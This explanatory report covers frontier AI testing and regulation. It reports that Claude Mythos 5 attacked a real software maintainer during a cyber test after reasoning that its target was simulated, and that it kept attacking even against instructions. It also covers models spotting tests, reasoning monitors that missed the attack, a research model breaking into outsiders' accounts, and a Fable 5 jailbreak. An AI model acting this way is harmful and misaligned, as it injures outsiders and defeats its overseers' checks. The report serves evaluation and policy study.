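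Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July attack in a simulation. They edited Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But it kept attacking, including in all 25 runs with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. That last result may exaggerate how readily the model ignores orders, because such an instruction would normally come from the user or developer, not from the model's own notes.

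Mythos 5 often gave the right answer and then did the wrong thing, so a quick questionnaire would have produced a falsely reassuring result. This is a serious problem for any behavioural test that relies on asking questions.

Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found in the model's reasoning supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The model often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers now use. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but did not have the training data to check.

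### Is testing itself safe?

An OpenAI spokesperson said that UK AISI's test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. That is a fair defence of the products but less reassuring about testing, because testers deliberately give a model an attack to carry out and remove the filters that would stop it. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in cyber tests of a kind it regularly runs before release. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open.

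UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October. Before resuming, it tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). iTnews reported that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause.

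Monitoring will help. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Safer tests may also be less informative. UK AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a model tested without it may look less capable than it is. The institute can build an imitation of the internet instead, but the model may detect that it is fake.

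### Models that recognise a test

After the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues used another model to simulate everything the tested model could see and do, including the websites it visited. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to find out why.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
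|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
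| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The newer Claude models' results could mean that Anthropic fixed the problem after Mythos 5, but these models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that somebody was testing their alignment (whether they would act as intended). Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at spotting the test.

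GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate the danger. In 89% of runs, the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that thinks nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it would outside the test. GPT-5.5's perfect score is not very reassuring either, since the model held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles. OpenAI's more capable later models attacked more often.

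In Anthropic's own imitation of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in UK AISI's exercises. Neither figure is wrong, because the two organisations used different scenarios and counted different actions. But a minister who had seen only one figure would have formed a very different view of the models from one who had seen only the other. In Anthropic's version, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the company was cautious about predicting their behaviour in the real world.

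Testers have made some progress in disguising tests. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes simulations of how models might behave while helping with research inside an AI company. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, reports that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish these simulations from real use, but still lists awareness of testing among the method's limitations. In the same month, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite the institute's precautions.

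More realistic tests can reduce the problem, but I don't expect them to end it, because the models that most need testing are also likely to be the best at noticing small inconsistencies.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 said the same about a real person, and OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of the real work its staff gave to models.

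### Short and shallow access

The AI Security Institute has called it an open question how far its quick tests can substitute for tests that take weeks. If a quick test misses a dangerous ability, nobody will order the slower test that might have found it.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a model's behaviour takes even longer to understand. In July 2026 the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. Its researchers then reran the models from different points in the transcripts and examined their internal activity. By September Anthropic had changed its view and thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It said it had kept the first analysis brief to disclose the incidents quickly. If a company can misread its own model, an outside tester with a week before launch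 is likely to do worse. METR has an initial eight weeks, extendable by agreement, to investigate the same four incidents.

How much access testers have also matters. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on the models' full written reasoning and called it crucial to understanding the incident at all, though they could not verify that the reasoning was honest. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, outside testers have mostly had to work through external interfaces.

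Better tests can use a short testing period more efficiently, for example by stopping early where the answer is already clear, but they can't lengthen it. Testers get more time and deeper access only if the company grants them or the law requires it to, and British law does not.

### Changes after the test

A test covers a model, its safeguards and the attack methods known at the time, and all of these can change. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A favourable safeguard test from January would not have covered it.

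Testers reply that they can test again after release, and UK AISI does. This is a fairly complete answer for a model that runs on the company's own computers, provided that somebody pays for the new tests and the company acts on them. It is less complete for a model whose weights have been published, because testers can then only warn people. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked well, but it might not survive fine-tuning by someone who had downloaded the model. Testers could fine-tune a model themselves before release to see how easily the protection breaks.

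### Risks outside the release test

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Two of Anthropic's four incidents support this. One involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the other an internal research model that broke into outsiders' accounts. The research model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. A test just before launch would have come too late to prevent either incident.

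Much of this risk depends on the company as well as the model. Testers would need to know what employees let the model do, which systems it can reach and who monitors it. UK AISI's simulations of research work can suggest how a model might behave inside a company, but not whether the company's controls would stop it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted controls on internal deployment and training among the gaps in British policy.

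GovAI proposes that companies let independent assessors work inside them continuously, with access much like an employee's and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Heads of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting such assessors. Such assessments are closer to inspecting a company than to testing a model before release.

A test before release also cannot fully show what will happen in the settings where people eventually use the model, and some uses will not exist until after release. A more accurate test of the model would not supply the missing information about those settings and uses.

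### What good and bad results are worth

UK AISI can reasonably reply that it never certified any model as safe. The UK government gave it the more modest mission "to minimise surprise", which is a fairer standard to judge it by. Its cyber tests have done well by that standard, because they gave defenders warning that models had become much better at attacking networks. Tests of behaviour have done worse, since Mythos 5's conduct surprised both the institute and the model's developer.

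People may take "tested" to mean "safe", especially when a company cites UK AISI's checks to defend itself, as Google DeepMind did in 2025.

Testers also argue, correctly, that finding a danger tells them more than failing to find one. A single successful attack proves that a model can carry it out under those conditions. If the attack fails, the model may still be capable of it, because the testers may have used poor prompts, stopped too early or run too few attempts. Successful attacks also need careful interpretation, since the model may have cheated, had a head start or known that its target was simulated, but these doubts usually concern how large the danger is rather than whether it exists.

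Tests are therefore better at justifying extra safeguards than at justifying fewer. A policy that lets a company release any model unless testers find a danger relies on the absence of a finding, which is the weaker kind of evidence. That evidence is weakest when the testers have had only a few days.

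## How does testing without a power to block differ from approving drugs and aircraft?

A company that agrees to a government test can release its model whatever the testers find, even if they have too little evidence to judge whether it is safe. By contrast, under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA must refuse a new drug if it has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe.

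### How a drug reaches the market

Before a company tries a drug on people, it sends the FDA animal data, manufacturing details and plans for human trials. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The FDA can also stop a trial at any time with a "clinical hold", for example because the volunteers face an unreasonable risk. Holds are rare, according to *Step 3* of the FDA's guide for patients, and reviewers often suggest improvements instead.

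Most drugs then have to get through three phases of trials.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Gather early evidence of benefit and more on side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Show benefit and find less common side effects | 25–30% |

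Multiplying the three percentages suggests that only 6% or 7% of drugs that enter human trials get through all of them. Companies abandon many of the others themselves, so the failure rate is not the rate at which the FDA refuses drugs.

A company has to prove that its drug is safe and that it works. To show that it works, the law requires "substantial evidence", meaning well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA usually expected two large trials. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one would normally be enough, and former officials criticised how the policy was developed, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The law already let the agency accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, so its leaders had the discretion to relax their demands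 without asking Congress.

The company must submit all its studies, including any from abroad. Specialists review each part, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. A decision usually takes six to 10 months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. A company that disagrees with a refusal can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.

Approval brings further duties. The company needs permission to change the formula, label or dose, and it cannot advertise unapproved uses. Inspectors can shut a factory that falls below minimum standards, according to the FDA's *Step 5*. The agency also collects reports of side effects, because trials miss rare ones. If none of 3,000 volunteers suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by the rule of three. The FDA can withdraw approval if later evidence shows that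 a drug is dangerous.

### The drug rule of 1938

The United States did not always demand this much. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, describes how S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

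Under that law, a company could sell its drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA intervened. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Part III*, so officials had roughly 10 a week to review.

In September 1960, William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly rejected the evidence as insufficient, and each rejection restarted the 60-day review period. Within about a year, foreign officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey's persistence kept it off the American market. But according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, Merrell had meanwhile distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients without the agency's knowledge, and the FDA later identified 17 cases of birth defects. The FDA's power to block sales did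 not control what Merrell did with the drug before sale. The same gap exists for AI models that are used before their public release.

Congress amended the drug law in October 1962 to require companies to prove that a drug works and get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. The amendments also tightened control of human trials. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 and found that about a third were ineffective.

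Voluntary testing with no power to object is weaker than even the 1938 rule, which let Kelsey stop a drug's sale by objecting in time. A tester at UK AISI who finds a serious problem can only tell the company and hope that it acts. Washington's voluntary framework gives officials up to 30 days with a model, the same time the FDA gets to review a proposed human trial, but they have nothing like the FDA's power to stop the trial with a clinical hold.

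AI testers do have one advantage over Kelsey. She worked mainly from what the company sent her, while UK AISI runs its own tests.

### How an aircraft gets certified

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately approves an aircraft's design, its production and each individual aircraft. A type certificate states that the maker has shown the design meets all applicable requirements. It does not allow anyone to fly the aircraft, according to GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*. The FAA's *How it Works* describes seven phases of work, which the agency shares with the manufacturer so that the company knows exactly what standards it must meet.

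Once the FAA has audited a company's quality controls, a production certificate allows the company to build copies of the approved design. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the holder of a production certificate can get "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. Production needs its own approval because a factory can build a sound design badly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

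If a fault appears in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying the affected aircraft.

FAA guidance sets a target of about one in a billion flight hours for failures that could destroy an airliner. No manufacturer could show this by testing alone, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from what they know about the parts. Suppose two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. The calculation works only if the engineers understand how each part fails and the design really has a backup.

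### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically based on a single sensor's readings. The FAA certified the design in March 2017. Bad readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, as American law allows. During development, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, letting it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots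 had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The FAA also responded slowly after the Lion Air crash. It ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to their flight manuals. That December, its staff estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and did not ground it until three days after the Ethiopian crash, later than many foreign regulators.

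The FAA had every legal power it needed, but its certification engineers did not know what they were certifying. This is a good argument for UK AISI's practice of testing models itself, and against any licensing system that relies on companies to describe their own products. But once the danger was obvious, the FAA used its legal power to keep the MAX grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software. UK AISI has no similar power over a model already on sale.

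### The three systems compared

| | New drug | New airliner | Voluntary model testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | No sale without FDA approval | No flight without the required FAA certificates | No duty to submit a model |
| Burden of proof | Maker must show safety and benefit | Maker must show that the design meets the rules | Testers must find a danger |
| Standard | Adequate safety tests and substantial evidence of benefit | Published airworthiness requirements | No binding pass mark |
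| Who decides | The FDA | The FAA, which delegates some checks to the maker | The company |
| Consequence of failure | No sale | No certificate | The company hears the findings and may add safeguards |
| Duties after release | Report problems, accept inspections and get approval for changes | Report faults and obey repair orders | None from the testing agreements, though some other laws require incident reports |

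The burden of proof probably matters more than it appears to in the table, because it affects who does the research. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that little was known about how drugs worked until companies had to produce evidence to sell them. AI companies also test their products, but they choose what to measure and how. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published its testing framework in September, so outsiders could not tell what standard American testers were applying.

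### Does the comparison suit a general-purpose model?

The FDA judges whether a drug is safe for the use on its label, not whether it is safe in general, and a trial can measure whether patients taking it for that use get better. Doctors do prescribe drugs for other purposes, but they can still learn something from the trials about what the drug does to a human body.

A general-purpose model has no such label. The same model can draft a letter or break into a computer network, and its developer cannot list everything that customers will try. Aircraft makers have a different advantage because investigators have spent decades working out why aircraft crash. MCAS showed that this knowledge has gaps, but engineers could at least have recognised that relying on one sensor was dangerous. Nobody can yet calculate a model's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts.

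Models also change much more often than drugs. Requiring approval for every update would be very slow, so someone would have to decide which updates need it.

These are good reasons to doubt that any agency could certify a model as safe for everything, but weaker reasons to reject a narrower rule aimed at a specific danger. For example, before releasing a model, a company might have to show that its safeguards stop novices from getting serious help with a biological weapon. UK AISI's trials with volunteers suggest that researchers can measure part of that danger. But such a rule would do nothing about other harms, such as a hospital's model giving bad advice.

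### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Of the main studies, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) gives the strongest support for an approval system. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares general-purpose models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices rather than with drugs. It finds the models at least as complex as those devices and potentially as dangerous. The report recommends that developers prove their case to a regulator before releasing a model, with a further approval for some high-risk uses. The institute acknowledges that this could favour large companies, which can more easily afford the cost, and that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow settings. It also worries about regulators depending on industry for expertise, which the 737 MAX suggests is a serious risk.

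The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks regulators have the most power when a product needs approval before sale, because companies then have the most reason to comply. But it thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications much better than general-purpose models, whose full range of uses nobody knows. For these models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. At a minimum, it wants developers to document their training data. It also argues that a regulator should ask whether an AI product works. Red-teaming looks only for faults, so a hospital can't use the results to judge whether the product is worth having.

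In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power, concluded that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically. Regulators would struggle, for example, to define the product and to weigh harms whose probability nobody can estimate. The risks can also spread from one system or user to others, and many organisations build and adapt a single model. Carpenter and Ezell thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more workable.

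*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and uses the FAA as its main template. It argues that a regulator could check each stage of frontier model development because only a few companies can afford to train these models, and they develop them in much the same way. As evidence of the FAA's success, it cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people who died in two crashes of the 737 MAX, whose design the FAA had certified, because both crashes happened abroad. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges that nobody has yet written a list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release.

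The disagreement between the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now depends largely on what approval would mean. AI Now is right that a regulator would have no good way to check whether a model is safe for any use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal looks much more practical if approval means that the developer has dealt with a few named dangers, though someone else would then have to address other harms. The Trump administration has rejected both kinds of approval. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

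### What testers can do without a veto

Testing can still influence companies through their customers. AI Now notes that the FDA has help from doctors, who can refuse to prescribe a drug, and insurers, who can refuse to pay for it. A bank choosing between models could use government test results in a similar way, but UK AISI keeps most of the details private. Publishing comparisons could put more pressure on companies, though companies might then stop volunteering their models.

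Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies". The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 suggest that goodwill can achieve something, but those fixes were a small sacrifice compared with cancelling a launch.

A test report could also matter in court. If officials had warned a company in writing about a fault, the company would find it much harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The victim's lawyers would first have to obtain the report, and would still have to prove that the model caused the injury, which AI Now describes as a major obstacle. A clean result might instead help the company by suggesting that it had taken reasonable care.

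Governments have more direct power as buyers. American agencies generally require cloud services to pass a security review under the FedRAMP programme before handling federal data. They could likewise refuse to buy any model that government testers had not examined. A company could still sell the model to everyone else, so this would work best on developers that want a lot of government business.

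Finally, officials can use a result to warn people, as Britain's NCSC did after GPT-6.2 Astra defeated UK AISI's hardest cyber range. Such warnings help most when the people at risk can act on them, for example by fixing their software. They also need to come early, but the NCSC's came 18 days after the tests ended, when the model was already on sale. A minimum period between test and release would give officials time to warn defenders before the release, even if they couldn't block it.

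## What happened when the US government began to restrict releases in 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted the distribution of a frontier model for the first time, and the developer, Anthropic, switched the model off worldwide that evening. Officials used export-control law, which was not formally connected to the voluntary tests that US agencies had run since 2024. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licence for frontier models.

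### The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because the model could find unknown software flaws and link them into complete attacks. The company gave it first to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 40 more American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the administration's response, largely because he feared attacks on the financial system.

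Foreign governments and businesses wanted the model too. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that one was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The episode still damaged trust, and the Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic's next launch.

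Anthropic and the US government were already fighting over military contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). This dispute makes it hard to tell how much of what followed was about the models rather than the company.

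### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On 21 May, the White House abandoned a draft order on frontier models. Officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and how compulsory the testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes. The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allowed up to 30 days.

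The order directed several agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold on it. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if the NSA director decides that it is above the threshold. Developers can ask for this decision while they are still building the model. They can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model after the government's review.

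The review is voluntary and 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could give officials two days and still comply with the order. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. The criteria are narrow in that they cover only cyberattack, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

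CAISI does not appear in the order, although it had signed testing agreements with three more companies four weeks earlier. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work on frontier models. They must consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent.

The clause disclaiming a mandatory licence is also narrow. The White House limited it to "this section" of the order, so it does not stop an agency from imposing a licence under another law. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already had, which included the Commerce Department's power over exports.

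### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among those who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing.

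The pause does not seem to have covered everything. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Officials may have exempted foreign models, or allowed this one report for some other reason. Either way, the public lost its main source of US government findings about American models just as those findings became more important.

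### Amazon's warning and the letter of 12 June

Also on 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says executives from other technology companies also raised concerns.

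On Friday, 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. The formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on short notice. By 10 p.m. it had turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

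### Was the jailbreak serious?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that the letter came only after Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. According to the company, the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details of the security concern.

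Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and largely agreed with Anthropic. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not chosen at random, but she is the only outside expert known to have commented after reading it.

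The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic had said that Fable's underlying abilities were too dangerous for the public, so the case for releasing it depended on the safeguards. If they failed badly, the company would in effect have released the model it had promised to hold back. But press accounts suggest that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no company could have provided. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025, and Anthropic warned that applying the standard to every company would stop all new frontier releases.

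It is more useful to ask how much more harm an attacker could do with a jailbroken Fable than with models already on sale. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer, said there was no meaningful difference. The government has published no evidence of one. Based on what is public, Anthropic has the stronger argument, although officials may have had classified evidence.

In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government a power to block releases, provided that the power came from a statute and the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay days before the letter of 12 June. He wanted outside assessments to inform the decision, and protection against political favouritism. The letter was based on no published standard and no outside assessment that anyone has identified,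 and its deadline left too little time for either.

### How the export-control letter worked

American export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department often makes new controls through public rulemaking, with time for comments. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter.

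The department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government does not publish them. Until June, officials had aimed the letters at particular foreign buyers, not at everyone who was not American.

The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

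### Was the letter valid?

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers a qualified defence in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He thinks the answer depends on what the government was controlling.

The model's weights are the easiest case, because they are technology that someone could copy and take abroad. But the weights stayed on servers, and Fable's customers only sent in questions and got answers back. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company might have needed to fix the problem.

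It is harder to say whether the model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled, so an answer that helped someone build such software might count as an export. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

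The legal case is weakest for a ban on all remote use. The Commerce Department had told companies in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power, although legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

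Mayer Brown also criticized the letter for not specifying which controlled item the models were supposedly necessary for, and for using a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to justify a worldwide restriction. But the firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing foreign spies. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI was harsher, telling Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

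The letter covered even a customer in Canada who asked Fable to summarise a contract, though that customer would have received neither the model's weights nor anything useful to a hacker. A restriction limited to the weights, or to help with attacks, would have been much easier to defend. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, which left little time for a court to decide.

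### The request to OpenAI

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model.

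OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to what it called a "small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the government. Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

The request had no legal force, but Altman probably found it easier to agree because he had just seen what could happen to a company that refused one. That may not have been the deciding factor, since OpenAI had reportedly been discussing the launch with officials since before the letter to Anthropic. The request also weakens the theory that the administration only wanted to punish Anthropic, although it negotiated with OpenAI and gave Anthropic just 90 minutes.

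### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington the weekend after the shutdown, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Lutnick made the first concession in a second letter on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again, but Fable 5 remained shut down. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

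On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Customers regained access on 1 July.

Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" implies a licensing authority, which the order of 2 June had not created. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that it showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

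### Did government testing lead to the restrictions?

There is no public sign that a government test result prompted the letter of 12 June. American and British officials had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside private testers and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says these testers together spent thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak. Fable then launched, and three days later the government acted on a problem that a private company had found after the release.

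| Decision | Known reason | Known role of government tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to partners, April | Anthropic's own judgement of the danger | None before the announcement |
| Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Amazon's warning, on top of existing distrust | Earlier tests had found no universal jailbreak |
| White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, June | "Mythos-like" capability | Officials had previewed the model, but no results are public |
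| Commerce Department lifts the controls, 30 June | Security commitments and a new risk evaluation | Officials said they had analysed and approved Fable 5 |

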